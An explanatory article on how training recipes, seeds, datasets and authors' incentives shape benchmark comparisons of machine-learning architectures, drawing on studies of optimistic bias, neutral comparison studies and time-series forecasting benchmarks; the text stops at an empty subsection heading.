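# How benchmark setups favour particular model architectures, and how to assess datasets independently of models

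## What it means to say that one architecture beats another

A machine-learning model has a fixed structure, called its architecture, and a large set of numbers, called its weights. The architecture consists of the model's layers and the way they connect. A training program adjusts the weights until the model's outputs fit a collection of examples. Researchers often propose new architectures, and their main evidence is usually a benchmark score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) divides a benchmark into four parts: a learning problem, a standard dataset with separate portions for training and evaluation, a metric that turns the model's answers into a number, and a public leaderboard. A typical paper reports that the new architecture A scored, say, 78 where the older architecture B scored 77, and concludes that A is better.

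Benchmarks score trained models, not architectures, and training involves many decisions that have nothing to do with the architecture. *The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2021) states, "A neural architecture does not have an inherent performance after training."

### From training run to results table

Most of those decisions make up the training recipe, which is everything the researcher fixes for training apart from the architecture and the data. It includes the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights), the learning rate (roughly, the size of each update), the length of training, augmentation (random alterations of the training examples), regularisation (measures to stop the model memorising the examples) and the input length. A hyperparameter is a setting that the researcher chooses before training, such as the learning rate.

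*Voltic* (2026), a paper on recurrent memory, makes an ordinary comparison of models on associative recall. In this task, a model reads a list of paired symbols, then sees one symbol from some of the pairs again and must supply the other. The models tested include recurrent models, which read a sequence in order and carry a memory of limited size, and a Transformer, which can look back at every earlier position directly. The Transformer is a baseline, an existing method against which researchers measure a new one.

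The researchers trained each model at three learning rates on the training set, the examples a model learns its weights from. They scored the results on a validation set, separate data for choosing between candidates, and kept the learning rate with the highest accuracy. These runs all used seed 600. A seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. The researchers then trained each model four more times at its chosen rate with new seeds, and scored all five runs on a test set of 8,192 further sequences not used to choose the rate. The results table gives the mean of the five runs with its standard error. As *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) notes, textbooks require a separate test set, since a score on data that also guided the choices may overstate the model's accuracy.

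Even in this careful setup, the models were not tuned in quite the same way. The Transformer did badly on one version of the task, so the researchers tried a fourth, lower learning rate for it, but kept to the original three for the recurrent models. Giving the baseline this extra chance was probably the right decision, but it depended on someone noticing the low score and choosing to act on it.

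It helps to write a score as S(a, r, d, m, s), where a is the architecture, r the recipe, d the dataset, m the metric and s the seed. The notation extends one from Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, who wrote accuracy as a function of architecture, training setting and measurement noise. Each of the other four arguments can move the score while the architecture stays the same:

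- **Seed.** Wightman and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 100 times with one recipe and different seeds. Accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, ran from 79.50 to 79.98 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.10.
- **Metric.** Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ArchSpace*, trained one language model with eleven combinations of learning rate and batch size (the amount of data behind each update). The combination with the lowest prediction error was not the one with the highest average on question-answering and mathematics tasks, though the two were close enough on both measures that noise might explain it.
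- **Dataset.** Ren, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ArchitectureIQ*, trained the same candidates, each a full specification of architecture and recipe, on pairs of synthetic datasets. For some pairs the winner changed with the dataset alone, even though a winner had to come out best across ten seeds.

The recipe is the argument that causes most of the confusion, and the rest of this section mainly concerns it.

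### Three claims behind one sentence

Fix the dataset and the metric, average over seeds, and the score becomes S(a, r). "A beats B" can then mean any of the following:

- **The shared-recipe claim:** A scores higher than B when both train with one stated recipe.
- **The best-recipe claim:** A with the recipe that suits A scores higher than B with the recipe that suits B.
- **The fixed-budget claim:** after a stated amount of tuning, such as 20 trial configurations each, A is expected to score higher than B.

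An invented example shows how far these can come apart. Two architectures train at three learning rates, with everything else equal and no noise.

| Learning rate | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 71 | 76 | B by 5 |
| Middle | 78 | 77 | A by 1 |
| High | 74 | 73 | A by 1 |
| Each at its own best | 78 | 77 | A by 1 |

Under the shared-recipe claim, B wins by 5 or A wins by 1, depending on the rate. Under the best-recipe claim, A wins by 1. Under the fixed-budget claim, the result depends on the budget. With one run, at a rate picked at random from the three, the expected score is 74.3 for A and 75.3 for B. With two runs at different rates, keeping the better result, the expected score is 76.7 for both. A comes out ahead only when all three rates are tried. An advocate of B could therefore publish the first row and an advocate of A the last, and both would be reporting accurate numbers.

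Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, carried out over 3,000 training runs on recall and copying tasks. Transformers did well over a wide range of learning rates. Mamba, a recent recurrent architecture, scored near zero on recall at most rates but almost perfectly within a narrow range. An earlier study used a coarser grid of rates, which could miss that range. Comparing the two architectures at a few widely spaced rates therefore mostly measures how well each tolerates a badly chosen rate.

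The best-recipe and fixed-budget claims can also agree on the winner but differ on the size of its lead. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) compared two Transformers that differ only in where they place the normalisation step, which rescales the signals inside the network. Each was trained on a translation task with 100 random configurations of the optimiser AdamW. The best BLEU scores, which measure translation quality, were 31.3 for one version and 30.8 for the other. When the researchers repeatedly resampled 20 of the trials and averaged the best score from each sample, the results were 31.0 and 29.7. The gap was wider with 20 trials because good configurations were harder to find for the weaker version.

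Best-recipe claims take a lot of computation to test, which is one reason they are rare. ArchSpace, a public platform for architecture research, lets contributors choose among three levels of search. At the level that needs the least computation, the new architecture uses the model size, learning rate and batch size that worked best for the baseline. At the most thorough level, the contributor searches for new values of all three. The first level tests a shared-recipe claim using the baseline's best values, so a new design that fails there might still pass after the thorough search. Wang and colleagues used about eleven times as much computation to search for a recipe for their one-billion-parameter model as a single training run with the finished recipe takes. Even a search like that can miss a better recipe, which may lie between the points of the grid.

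### Interaction: when a recipe can change the order

Statisticians have a standard way to separate these influences. Write each score as a sum:

score = overall mean + architecture effect + recipe effect + interaction + noise

The architecture effect is the difference between an architecture's average result over all the recipes and the overall mean. The recipe effect is the difference between a recipe's average result over all the architectures and that same mean. The interaction is the extra help or harm, beyond these two effects and apart from noise, that a particular recipe gives a particular architecture.

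In the invented example, the overall mean is 74.8, and the architecture effects are −0.5 for A and +0.5 for B. The recipe effects of the three learning rates are −1.3, +2.7 and −1.3. The interaction for A is −2 at the low rate and +1 at each of the others, and B's interactions have the opposite signs. A's score of 71 at the low rate is 74.8 − 0.5 − 1.3 − 2.

Subtracting B's score from A's at a single learning rate cancels the overall mean and the recipe effect, which are the same for both architectures, and leaves only the architecture effects, the interaction and the noise. A recipe that lifts every architecture by the same amount therefore cannot change their order. In the example, the architecture effects put A one point behind B, and the interaction shifts A's score relative to B's by −4, +2 and +2 points at the three learning rates. B therefore leads by 5 points at one learning rate,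 and A leads by 1 point at each of the other two.

When two architectures are trained with different recipes, the effect of the recipe no longer cancels out of the comparison. Recipes usually differ when an author copies a baseline's score from an old paper. Wightman and colleagues list ResNet-50 at 76.1 per cent on ImageNet with a widely used older recipe. DeiT-S, an image Transformer of about the same size, scored 79.8 in its original publication, 3.7 points higher. When they tuned a recipe for each model, with the same training length and batch size, the scores were 79.9 and 80.4, a gap of only 0.5 points.

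They then swapped the two recipes, which makes a real version of the invented table:

| | Recipe tuned for ResNet-50 | Recipe tuned for DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9 | 79.2 |
| DeiT-S | 79.6 | 80.4 |

Averaged over the architectures, the recipes are almost equally good (79.75 and 79.8). Nearly all of the recipe's effect is an interaction with the architecture, as DeiT-S goes from 0.3 points behind ResNet-50 to 1.2 ahead. If all four entries vary with the seed as much as ResNet-50 did over its 100 runs, that swing of 1.5 points is far too large to be luck. ResNet-50's narrow win is less certain. Its 79.9 came from a seed that landed above average. The mean over 100 seeds was 79.72, only about 0.1 above a single run of DeiT-S, so the reversal of the order that made the example famous depends on a result close to a tie.

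Sometimes the effect of an architectural change depends on one part of the training recipe. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, an image classifier was trained with the Nesterov optimiser before and after a small change to the step size in its last block of layers. Without warm-up, a short period in which the learning rate rises gradually, the change raised the error from 3.8 to 7.3 per cent. With warm-up, both versions had an error of 3.8 per cent. A researcher who tested only without warm-up would have concluded that the change was a bad idea.

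All these effects depend on which recipes the study includes. In the invented example, removing the low learning rate leaves A ahead by exactly 1 everywhere, with no interaction. B had the higher average only because that rate was included. Interactions also depend on the scale of the metric, since a gap that is constant in accuracy may not be constant in the logarithm of the error. A reversal of order, however, remains under any rescaling that keeps higher scores higher.

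With only one run for each pairing, an interaction cannot be distinguished from noise. In *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023) show formally that when the variance of scores is split in this way, the residual term contains both. Separating them requires repeated runs. One can then fit the statistical model with and without the interaction term and test whether including it improves the fit by more than chance would explain.

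Repetition does not catch every error. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes a test of whether removing a component from a language model changed how much the model gained from a certain treatment of the data. The estimated interaction was −0.69. Both architectures had used the same seed, but the program drew its random numbers in a different order for each, so 53 of the 140 blocks of weights they had in common started from different values. After the researchers copied the starting weights across, the estimate was +0.07, and its margin of error included zero.

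*Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks* (2026) ranks the same set of recipe changes on each of 20 image architectures and compares the rankings for every pair. With no noise and no interaction between architecture and recipe, the rank correlation would be 1. The average was 0.46, which suggests that advice about recipes only partly carries over from one architecture to another.

*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) found the opposite extreme in thousands of automated experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam video. The choice of architecture explained 94 per cent of the variation in scores on one dataset and 75 per cent on another, which leaves little room for interaction. But "architecture" there included the choice of a pretrained feature extractor. The best score was 0.92 with an extractor trained on video and 0.56 with one of the extractors trained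 on still images, a gap that no training recipe closes. Interaction matters when architectures are a point or two apart, as they often are in papers that announce a new design.

### Which claim matters to whom

A practitioner who wants to swap a new architecture into a working training pipeline, changing nothing else, needs to know whether it beats the current one when both use that pipeline's training recipe. A win under another recipe is weak evidence of this if the architectures' relative performance depends heavily on the recipe.

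A scientist who wants to explain why a design works mostly needs the best-recipe claim. Earlier work on associative recall had concluded that recurrent models could solve the task only if their internal memory was about as large as the sequence was long. Okpekpe and Orvieto searched learning rates more finely and got Mamba to solve it with much less memory, so the supposed limit on what Mamba can represent was largely a difficulty in training it. The scientist should still keep the shared-recipe results, because being easier to train is also a reason a design works.

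Someone choosing an architecture on a fixed budget needs a comparison made at roughly that budget. In the invented example, someone who can do only one run should choose B, even though A would win after a full search.

All three claims hold the dataset fixed, but the ranking can also change with the dataset. Wightman and colleagues also scored their four models on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test photographs, and DeiT-S led under both recipes. Freiesleben and Zezulka write that benchmark scores "at best measure performance relative to a specific dataset and learning problem." They cite an estimate that about a fifth of ImageNet's images have more than one plausible label, although the benchmark accepts only one as correct. More seeds or fairer tuning would not expose that fault, since every architecture is scored against the same labels. The ranking cannot show that the dataset is good either,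 because calling a dataset good for putting A above B assumes that A is better. Establishing whether a dataset reveals the ability it is supposed to test therefore requires evidence other than the scores of the architectures being compared.

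## Why authors tend to find that their own method wins

In the invented example, advocates of architectures A and B could each publish an accurate table in which their own architecture won. In practice, the person running a comparison is usually an advocate, because most comparisons appear in papers that introduce one of the competing methods. Researchers have measured how this affects results mainly for methods other than architectures, such as procedures for rebalancing data or grouping patients. People who design architectures have the same incentives, though the size of the effect could differ.

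### How the incentive works

A researcher who has spent months developing a method needs a paper to show for it. *Optimistic bias in the evaluation of statistical methods* (Sauer, 2025) says that journals and conferences require new methods to outperform existing ones, often without stating it. Sauer found a rare admission of this pressure in a 2023 preprint on MBCdeg, a method for analysing gene activity. The developers wrote that they had claimed high performance because "a new method needs to have some merits in order to be accepted". The published version left that passage out.

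This condition distorts the literature even if every team is honest. Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013), in *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, imagine ten teams that have the same promising idea, which does not work. Eight get disappointing results and publish nothing. The ninth sees a significant improvement by luck, and the tenth adjusts its method until it wins. Readers then find two papers in favour of the idea and none against. If each of ten teams has a 5 per cent chance of a false win by luck alone, the chance that at least one of them gets one is about 40 per cent.

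A single team also puts uneven effort into the methods it compares. The developers know their own method best and care most about its score. When it does badly, they look for a programming error, but they may accept a baseline's bad score without checking it. They may also leave the baseline at settings that an expert in it would have changed.

Finally, the people who propose a method also choose the datasets, the competing methods and the evaluation criteria. Most of these choices have several defensible options, and readers usually see only the one the team settled on.

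### Selection, optimisation and expertise

Sometimes researchers deliberately select favourable results. A researcher might test a method on twenty datasets, see it lose on eight, and report the other twelve as if they were the whole study.

Developers can get a similar result without dishonesty. They change a component, run the method on their usual datasets, and keep the change if the score goes up. Suppose they try ten equally good variants whose measured scores differ only by random noise with a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring variant will on average score about 1.5 points above its true level. The developers will report that variant in good faith, but the extra 1.5 points will disappear on new data.

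Sauer thinks this bias is more often unconscious than deliberate. Authors may have to leave out some results to meet a page limit, or change a setting after a run crashes. Each decision has a legitimate reason, but when the right choice is unclear, people tend to choose what favours the result they hope for.

Authors can also find that their own method wins because they know it better, without any bias. A developer who knows which settings suit a method may get a genuine score that a newcomer cannot match. Sauer therefore separates unequal expertise from unequal effort. Researchers who know one method better can still try equally hard with both. A comparison becomes unfair when they tune their own method at length and leave the others at their defaults. Even a fair comparison by a method's developers, though, may overstate how well it would perform for a reader who is not an expert in it.

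### How often authors win

Boulesteix and colleagues screened about 5,100 articles published between 2010 and 2012 in seven journals in bioinformatics, computational statistics and machine learning. They found 55 that used real data to compare at least two methods for supervised classification, in which a program learns from labelled examples to label new ones. Of these, 43 introduced a new method, and none concluded that it was worse than the existing ones. The other 12 compared only existing methods, and 5 of them named no clear winner.

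Although authors never found their own method worse, only about a third of the 43 articles appear to have claimed an outright win. Boulesteix and colleagues sorted the articles into three groups of similar size, though they admit the sorting was subjective. Authors in the first group claimed general superiority, those in the second claimed similar accuracy along with some other advantage, such as speed, and those in the third claimed only similar performance.

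A more recent audit, *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026), covers research on SMOTE, a 2002 method for data in which one class is much rarer than the others. SMOTE creates artificial examples of the rare class by picking a real example and one of its nearest neighbours in that class, and placing a new point at random on the line between them. The audit examined 71 empirical studies, 69 of which proposed a method. In 68 of the 69, the authors ranked their own method best overall, 27 times without any stated exception and 41 times with one.

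In the remaining study, a 2025 preprint, Yadav and Vijay found their new method no better than three simple alternatives: giving more weight to errors on the rare class, duplicating rare examples at random, or leaving the data unchanged. Theirs was also the only one of the 69 studies with a protocol registered in advance.

Authors almost never concluded that their own method had lost, but the individual scores were less one-sided. In 29 papers, authors printed scores for their own method and for plain SMOTE on each dataset. Leaving out ties, the new method had the better score in 79.0 per cent of 1,395 comparisons, and 24 of the 29 papers included at least one comparison that SMOTE won.

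Intharah and colleagues also found that in 35 of the 71 studies, the authors had chosen the settings of their own method, or the amount of rebalancing, by looking at results on the evaluation data. That share rose from 36 per cent of studies before 2010 to 54 per cent since 2021. In one paper, the authors picked their method's configuration from 294 candidates and SMOTE's from 2. New methods won slightly less often on altered or generated datasets (75.3 per cent) than on original data (80.1 per cent), which does not support the suspicion that authors alter or generate datasets in ways that suit their method.

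The audit has weaknesses. Its sample favoured highly cited papers, which may have reported more impressive wins than the rest of the literature. AI agents did most of the reading and coding, following the researchers' written rules. But a check of 20 of the codes for how studies evaluated their methods found no errors, and it is relatively easy to code whether a paper ranks its own method first.

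### Telling progress from bias

If a field is making progress, new methods should usually beat old ones, so a high win rate does not by itself prove bias. In the SMOTE literature, a method that leads in one study ranks below the newly proposed one in every later study that includes it. Either steady progress or steady bias would produce this pattern, so the order of the methods does not distinguish between them.

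A better test is to take two methods that the newer one's developers compared, and check whether the result holds when researchers with no stake in either method compare them. A real improvement should keep most of its advantage. *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021) applied this test to methods that clean up raw data from a chip measuring chemical marks on DNA. The team extracted 19 pairs of methods from 27 papers. Each pair appeared both in the paper introducing the newer method and in at least one later paper by other researchers.

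The newer method won 18 of the 19 introductory comparisons, or 94.7 per cent. In the 77 later comparisons of the same pairs, it won 64.3 per cent, counting a tie as half a win. If the newer methods were no better than the older ones, they would be expected to win about 50 per cent. They therefore seem to have been better on average, but their developers also seem to have overstated how reliably they won. The gap narrows when Buchka and colleagues count the separate tests within each paper, with the newer method winning 83.2 per cent in introductory papers and 61.2 per cent in later ones.

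Using the same pairs on both sides rules out the explanation that the later papers happened to include weaker new methods. But the person extracting the results knew which papers were introductory, and recorded only which method won, not by how much. The comparisons also overlap too much for ordinary confidence intervals to be valid. Many of the later papers introduced a third method, so their authors had no reason to prefer one baseline to the other, but they may not have taken much care with either.

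Independent work suggests that newer methods improve only slightly on SMOTE. Intharah and colleagues describe a 2019 benchmark in which Kovács ran 85 methods for creating rare-class examples on 104 datasets. One of his measures was AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. For each of the four learning algorithms he used, the best method's AUC was on average between 0.003 and 0.009 higher than plain SMOTE's. That may well be progress, but it is small given 17 years of papers reporting wins.

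### Swapping the study designs

A drop in a method's performance in later comparisons could come from bias, a lack of expertise or a change of datasets. In *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, Nießl (now Sauer), Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these causes with an experiment. They took two papers that each introduced a method for the same task, reproduced both papers' main results, and then evaluated each method with the other paper's study design. They had developed none of the methods, and they fixed the settings before looking at the results.

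They did this for two tasks, with two methods each. They accepted only papers with public R code that ran without errors. Such papers were so hard to find that they stopped after two per task. The four methods therefore come from unusually open research teams.

The first task was to find cancer subtypes by grouping patients according to several kinds of molecular measurement. One sign of a meaningful grouping is that survival times differ significantly between groups. The PINSPlus paper tested its method on 34 datasets against three competitors and looked only at survival. The NEMO paper used 10 datasets and nine competitors, of which Nießl's team could run seven. It also checked whether the groups differed in clinical variables such as tumour progression.

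The second task was to find genes whose activity differs between two groups of samples. The methods were SFMEB and MBCdeg. Both development teams relied mainly on simulated data, where the right answer is known, and measured success by the AUC.

| Method | With its own paper's design | With the other paper's design |
|---|---|---|
| PINSPlus | Significant survival differences in 25 of 34 datasets, the strongest of any method in 21 | Among the worst three of eight methods by number of datasets with significant survival differences |
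| NEMO | First by number of datasets with significant survival differences | Still ahead of all three competitors, with significant differences in 16 of 34 datasets |
| SFMEB | Highest median AUC in 13 of 15 simulated settings | Below every competitor in 17 of 24 settings, clearly first in 5 |
| MBCdeg | Good results when fewer than half the genes differed, outright failures in some other settings | Below every competitor in 10 of 15 settings |

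Three of the four methods did worse with the other team's design. To find out why, Nießl and colleagues swapped the parts of the design one at a time. PINSPlus came first on survival on its developers' datasets, whichever competitors and criteria they used, but was among the worst on the NEMO team's datasets. The simulated data also made most of the difference for SFMEB and MBCdeg, while changing the competitors had little effect.

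The result for PINSPlus is surprising because both teams took their data from the same public archive. The PINSPlus team's 34 cancer types included all ten of the NEMO team's, and the PINSPlus paper reported significant survival differences in nine of those ten. But the two teams prepared the data differently. For breast cancer, for example, the PINSPlus team kept 363,763 measurements of chemical marks on DNA, while the NEMO team kept only the 5,000 that varied most. Nießl and colleagues attributed the change in performance mainly to this kind of preparation, which few readers would think of as part of the comparison.

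The experimenters do not accuse anyone of rigging a design. An error in the SFMEB paper even understated SFMEB's lead, because a software default had miscalculated some AUC values. Some of the decline may be due to the experimenters' inexperience, since the PINSPlus developers might have prepared the NEMO team's data differently before applying their method. Some may also have occurred because the designs did not suit the methods' purposes. SFMEB's main attraction is that it avoids an error-prone step called normalisation, and the MBCdeg team's simulations gave it little chance to benefit from that. Similarly, some of the SFMEB team's simulations had only one sample per group, and it is unclear whether MBCdeg was meant for such data.

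NEMO, the one method that held up, also had the evaluation design that was hardest to adjust in its favour, because its developers reused the design of a benchmark study they had published before NEMO existed. This fits the idea that results hold up better when the design is fixed in advance, but it is a single case. Four methods, each tested on one new design, are too small a sample to show how common such declines are.

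### When the authors also build the benchmark

Developers have even more control when they create the test data themselves. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examined five collections of faults that researchers use to test tools for finding or repairing mistakes in neural-network programs. Each entry pairs a faulty program with a corrected one, usually taken from a question on the programmers' site Stack Overflow.

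By their count, four of the five collections were made to evaluate the approach proposed in the same paper. Three of these, DeepLocalize, DeepFD and SFData, came from papers that introduced a tool. The fourth, TFBugs2018, is a doubtful case because it came from a study of the causes and symptoms of faults. The remaining collection, Defects4ML, came from a paper whose main purpose was to build a benchmark.

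Jahangirova and colleagues compared 305 entries with their original sources. Only 47 (15.4 per cent) met all four of their conditions for a real fault: the faulty code, the correction and the training data had to match the source, and the data had to be realistic. The faulty code and its correction both matched the source in 71 per cent of the entries from Defects4ML and 76 per cent of those from TFBugs2018, compared with 34, 17 and 31 per cent in the three collections built alongside a tool.

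In one DeepFD entry, a programmer's digit classifier was only 10 per cent accurate because of a mistake in scaling the data. The accepted answer fixed the mistake, which raised accuracy to 95 per cent. The benchmark's corrected version also changed the batch size and the activation functions in the last two layers. A tool that flagged the activation functions could therefore get credit for finding a fault that the original program never had.

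The audit does not show that such changes helped the tools of the people who made them. Five collections are also too few to establish that building a tool caused the changes. SFData, for instance, studied mismatched array sizes, which gave little reason to preserve every other setting. But one team's choices can affect later work. DeepFD took 34 of its 52 faults from sources that DeepLocalize had already selected.

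Developers sometimes have to build their own benchmark. NEMO can handle patients who lack one type of measurement, but the PINSPlus team's benchmark included no such patients because PINSPlus cannot use them. A rule against developers building their own benchmarks would have hidden this strength of NEMO. A reasonable compromise is for developers to report results on both their own benchmark and one that somebody else designed.

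### Neutral studies and preregistration

Boulesteix and colleagues argue that developers should show that a method is promising and leave the real comparison to others. They call a comparison study neutral if its main purpose is to compare methods, and if its authors are reasonably impartial and choose the methods, datasets and criteria on rational grounds. Later writers add that the authors should know all the methods about equally well.

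Such studies take a lot of work and bring less prestige than a new method, which probably explains why only 12 of the 55 articles in the survey were pure comparisons. They are also less decisive than they sound, because even a neutral team has to choose datasets and how to prepare them, and PINSPlus shows how much can depend on those choices. The median comparison in the survey used only five datasets, so a second neutral team could easily reach a different ranking.

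Evaluators who are equally familiar with all the methods may know none of them well. One solution is to invite the developers to run their own methods while somebody else controls the data. The results then show what experts can achieve, which may not be what an ordinary user needs to know. Sauer also points out that the people who know a method best tend to like it. This makes it hard to run the ideal test for bias, in which many impartial teams with the same expertise as the original authors would repeat a study on exactly the same question.

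Preregistration instead constrains the original authors. Before running the study, they publish a protocol that names the datasets, competing methods, criteria and tuning rules, and afterwards they report any departures from it. If they cannot make a decision in advance, they can register a rule for making it, such as dropping any method that fails on more than a stated share of the datasets. This makes it much harder to change the design quietly after seeing the results. Preregistration requires little computation, but it takes planning, and Sauer knows of few templates for the protocols.

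Nießl and colleagues note that a protocol does not stop authors from choosing a favourable design at the start. They suggest borrowing the design of someone else's earlier study, at least as an additional test. Preregistration is also weaker for public benchmarks than for clinical trials, where researchers register before collecting any data. A developer may have spent months improving a method on the public datasets that the protocol later names. To avoid this, the developer has to set some datasets aside before development begins.

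There is little direct evidence that preregistration changes conclusions. The SMOTE literature has one registered study with an unfavourable result, by Yadav and Vijay, and two other explanations also fit that result. Researchers who are willing to register a protocol may be more willing to report a failure anyway. Yadav and Vijay were also the only authors among the 71 studies to compare their method with plain class weighting, a baseline that needs little computation and is hard to beat.

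Sauer also recommends an easier precaution, relabelling the methods A, B and C before analysing the scores. The analyst then cannot steer a late decision towards a favourite, although someone on the team still has to know which method each label stands for to investigate failed runs.

All of these measures depend on what journals will accept. If the authors' method loses in a registered study and no journal will publish the study, readers still see only the wins. Buchka and colleagues ask editors and reviewers to accept new methods that are better in some situations and worse in others. Boulesteix and colleagues doubt that every failed idea deserves its own paper, since most ideas fail, and propose that researchers report their failures in large comparison studies.

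## One training recipe applied to every architecture

A team may apply one training recipe to every architecture to treat them all alike and avoid tuning a favourite, but the shared recipe can still favour the architecture it was developed on. People usually develop a recipe while working on one architecture, and others may need a different learning rate, more or less regularisation, longer training or longer inputs.

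To see how large the effect is, let an architecture's penalty be the amount it loses by training with the shared recipe instead of its own best one. Then, apart from noise:

A's lead under the shared recipe = A's lead when each has its best recipe − (A's penalty − B's penalty)

One architecture's lead over another is the same under a shared training recipe as under separately tuned recipes only if both lose the same amount of performance by sharing. If the team tuned the shared recipe fully on architecture B, B loses no performance and architecture A may lose some but cannot gain any, so the comparison may understate A's performance relative to B's but cannot overstate it.

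Wightman and colleagues swapped training recipes between two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and DeiT-S. DeiT-S led by 0.5 points when each model used its own recipe. Under ResNet-50's recipe, DeiT-S lost 0.8 points, which put it 0.3 behind. Under DeiT-S's recipe, ResNet-50 lost 0.7 points, which widened DeiT-S's lead to 1.2. The result therefore depended mainly on which recipe the two models shared.

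### Why the best settings differ

Han (2026) ran into this problem repeatedly while training the hierarchical language model in *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers*. An ordinary Transformer passes text through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. The hierarchical model has a fast block that runs at every step of the computation and a slow block that runs every few steps, and each block reuses the same weights every time it runs. One update to the fast block therefore changes many steps at once, which makes large updates risky.

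Han scored each model by its loss on held-out text, measured in nats. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next, so lower is better. A four-step version of the hierarchical model became unstable during training and finished at 5.52 nats. It reached 4.45 after Han lowered the learning rate, shrank the starting weights, doubled the warm-up to 1,000 updates and halved the cap on the gradient, the signal that determines each update.

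A longer warm-up did not always help. A narrower version with 36 steps reached 4.36 nats in 10,000 updates with a warm-up of 1,000, but finished at 6.11 with a warm-up of 2,000, even though the second run was twice as long. Han thinks the longer warm-up probably caused the worse result. Ordinary Transformers needed adjustments too. One with 12 layers finished at 7.59 nats in a first attempt and at 5.40 with corrected settings.

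A fixed number of updates also favours architectures that learn quickly. After 10,000 updates, a 2-layer Transformer had a loss of 4.51, slightly lower than the 4.56 of a 4-layer Transformer with 1.7 times as many weights, probably because the larger model needed more training. The 12-layer Transformer reached a loss of 4.25 when Han trained it for 60,000 updates at a lower learning rate.

Using the same regularisation strength for every architecture can disadvantage either the flexible ones or the simpler ones. A flexible architecture may memorise a small dataset unless regularisation is strong, but regularisation that strong may stop a simpler architecture from fitting the data well.

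### A fixed input length in forecasting

The effect of input length is easiest to see in forecasting, where a model reads a series of past values, such as hourly electricity use, and predicts the values that follow. Researchers commonly give every model 96 past values and vary the number it must predict, called the horizon, between 96, 192, 336 and 720.

*Deep Time Series Models* (2024) introduced TSLib, a widely used library for comparing such models, and reported two comparisons of long-term forecasts. In both, the team searched for a suitable depth and width for each model but gave every model the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data. One comparison used an input length of 96 for every dataset except a short one on illness. In the other, the team also searched over input lengths of 96, 192, 336 and 512.

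*There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Brigato, Morand and colleagues, 2025) lists the three best models in each comparison. PatchTST is a Transformer that cuts each series into short patches, iTransformer is a Transformer that models relations between different series, and N-BEATS is built from simpler, fully connected layers. The scores are mean squared errors (MSE) averaged over datasets, so lower is better.

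| Model | Input length 96 | Input length searched | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| iTransformer | 0.342 | 0.317 | 0.025 |
| N-BEATS | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.058 |
| PatchTST | 0.373 | 0.305 | 0.068 |

The models' ranking reverses completely between the two settings. Brigato and colleagues describe these settings as shared and searched hyperparameters, but both use a shared learning rate, so the reversal probably comes mostly from the input length. Every model improved with the search, and PatchTST improved almost three times as much as iTransformer.

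After the search, the three models are only 0.012 apart, so their new order could easily change with other datasets or seeds. A safer conclusion is that iTransformer's lead of about 0.03 depended on the short input. The TSLib team's broader conclusion, that Transformers forecast best, held in that a Transformer came first both times.

One possible explanation is that iTransformer can make up for a short history by using other series, while PatchTST uses only the series it is predicting. Most researchers compare methods at an input length of 96, but they have paid little attention to the choice of length, as Abdelmalak (2025) points out in *How Biased is Time Series Forecasting*.

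Using the same input length for every model can put a simple baseline such as DLinear at a disadvantage. Zeng, Chen and colleagues proposed DLinear in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* as a challenge to the elaborate Transformers of the time. The model splits a series into components and applies a linear formula to each. Brigato and colleagues recount that its designers warned that it underfits when the input is shorter than 336 time steps. The 2023 paper that introduced TimesNet nevertheless set the input length to 96 for every model by default, with the stated aim of a fair comparison.

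On the Weather dataset with a horizon of 96, papers that used shared settings report an MSE of about 0.196 for DLinear. With a hyperparameter search that included the input length, the MSE was 0.176, about 10 per cent lower. Brigato and colleagues ran their own search, which also covered the learning rate, and reduced the MSE from 0.198 to 0.168.

This shows that the short input hurt DLinear, but not that it hurt DLinear more than its rivals. Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2025), in *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, report errors for both models at both input lengths:

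| Dataset and input length | DLinear | PatchTST | DLinear's deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, 96 | 0.199 | 0.174 | 0.025 |
| Weather, 336 | 0.173 | 0.148 | 0.025 |
| Traffic, 96 | 0.609 | 0.355 | 0.254 |
| Traffic, 336 | 0.407 | 0.345 | 0.062 |

On Weather, the longer input helped PatchTST and DLinear equally. On Traffic, which records how busy roads are, DLinear trailed PatchTST by about four times as much with the short input as with the long one. The results for the two input lengths come from separate experiments, so other settings may also have differed. PatchTST won all four comparisons, so the short input exaggerated a weakness on Traffic that DLinear also showed with the long input. Other linear models may have more to gain from tuning. *Linear Regression as a Litmus Test for Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks* reports that carefully tuned linear regression beats many deep models,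 including iTransformer.

The 2024 paper on TimeMixer, a model that processes a series at several time resolutions, reports results both with shared hyperparameters and after a hyperparameter search for each model. Brigato and colleagues found that TimeMixer had the lowest MSE in 93.8 per cent of tasks with shared hyperparameters and 81.2 per cent after the search, which is consistent with 30 and 26 wins out of 32. After the search, most of its losses were to PatchTST.

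TimeMixer therefore kept most of its wins, and to their credit, its designers reported both results. But when Brigato and colleagues ran their own search, TimeMixer, iTransformer and PatchTST performed about equally well, and no model won consistently across their wider study. The outcome seems to depend both on whether a team searches and on how it searches.

### Equal hyperparameters that were not equal

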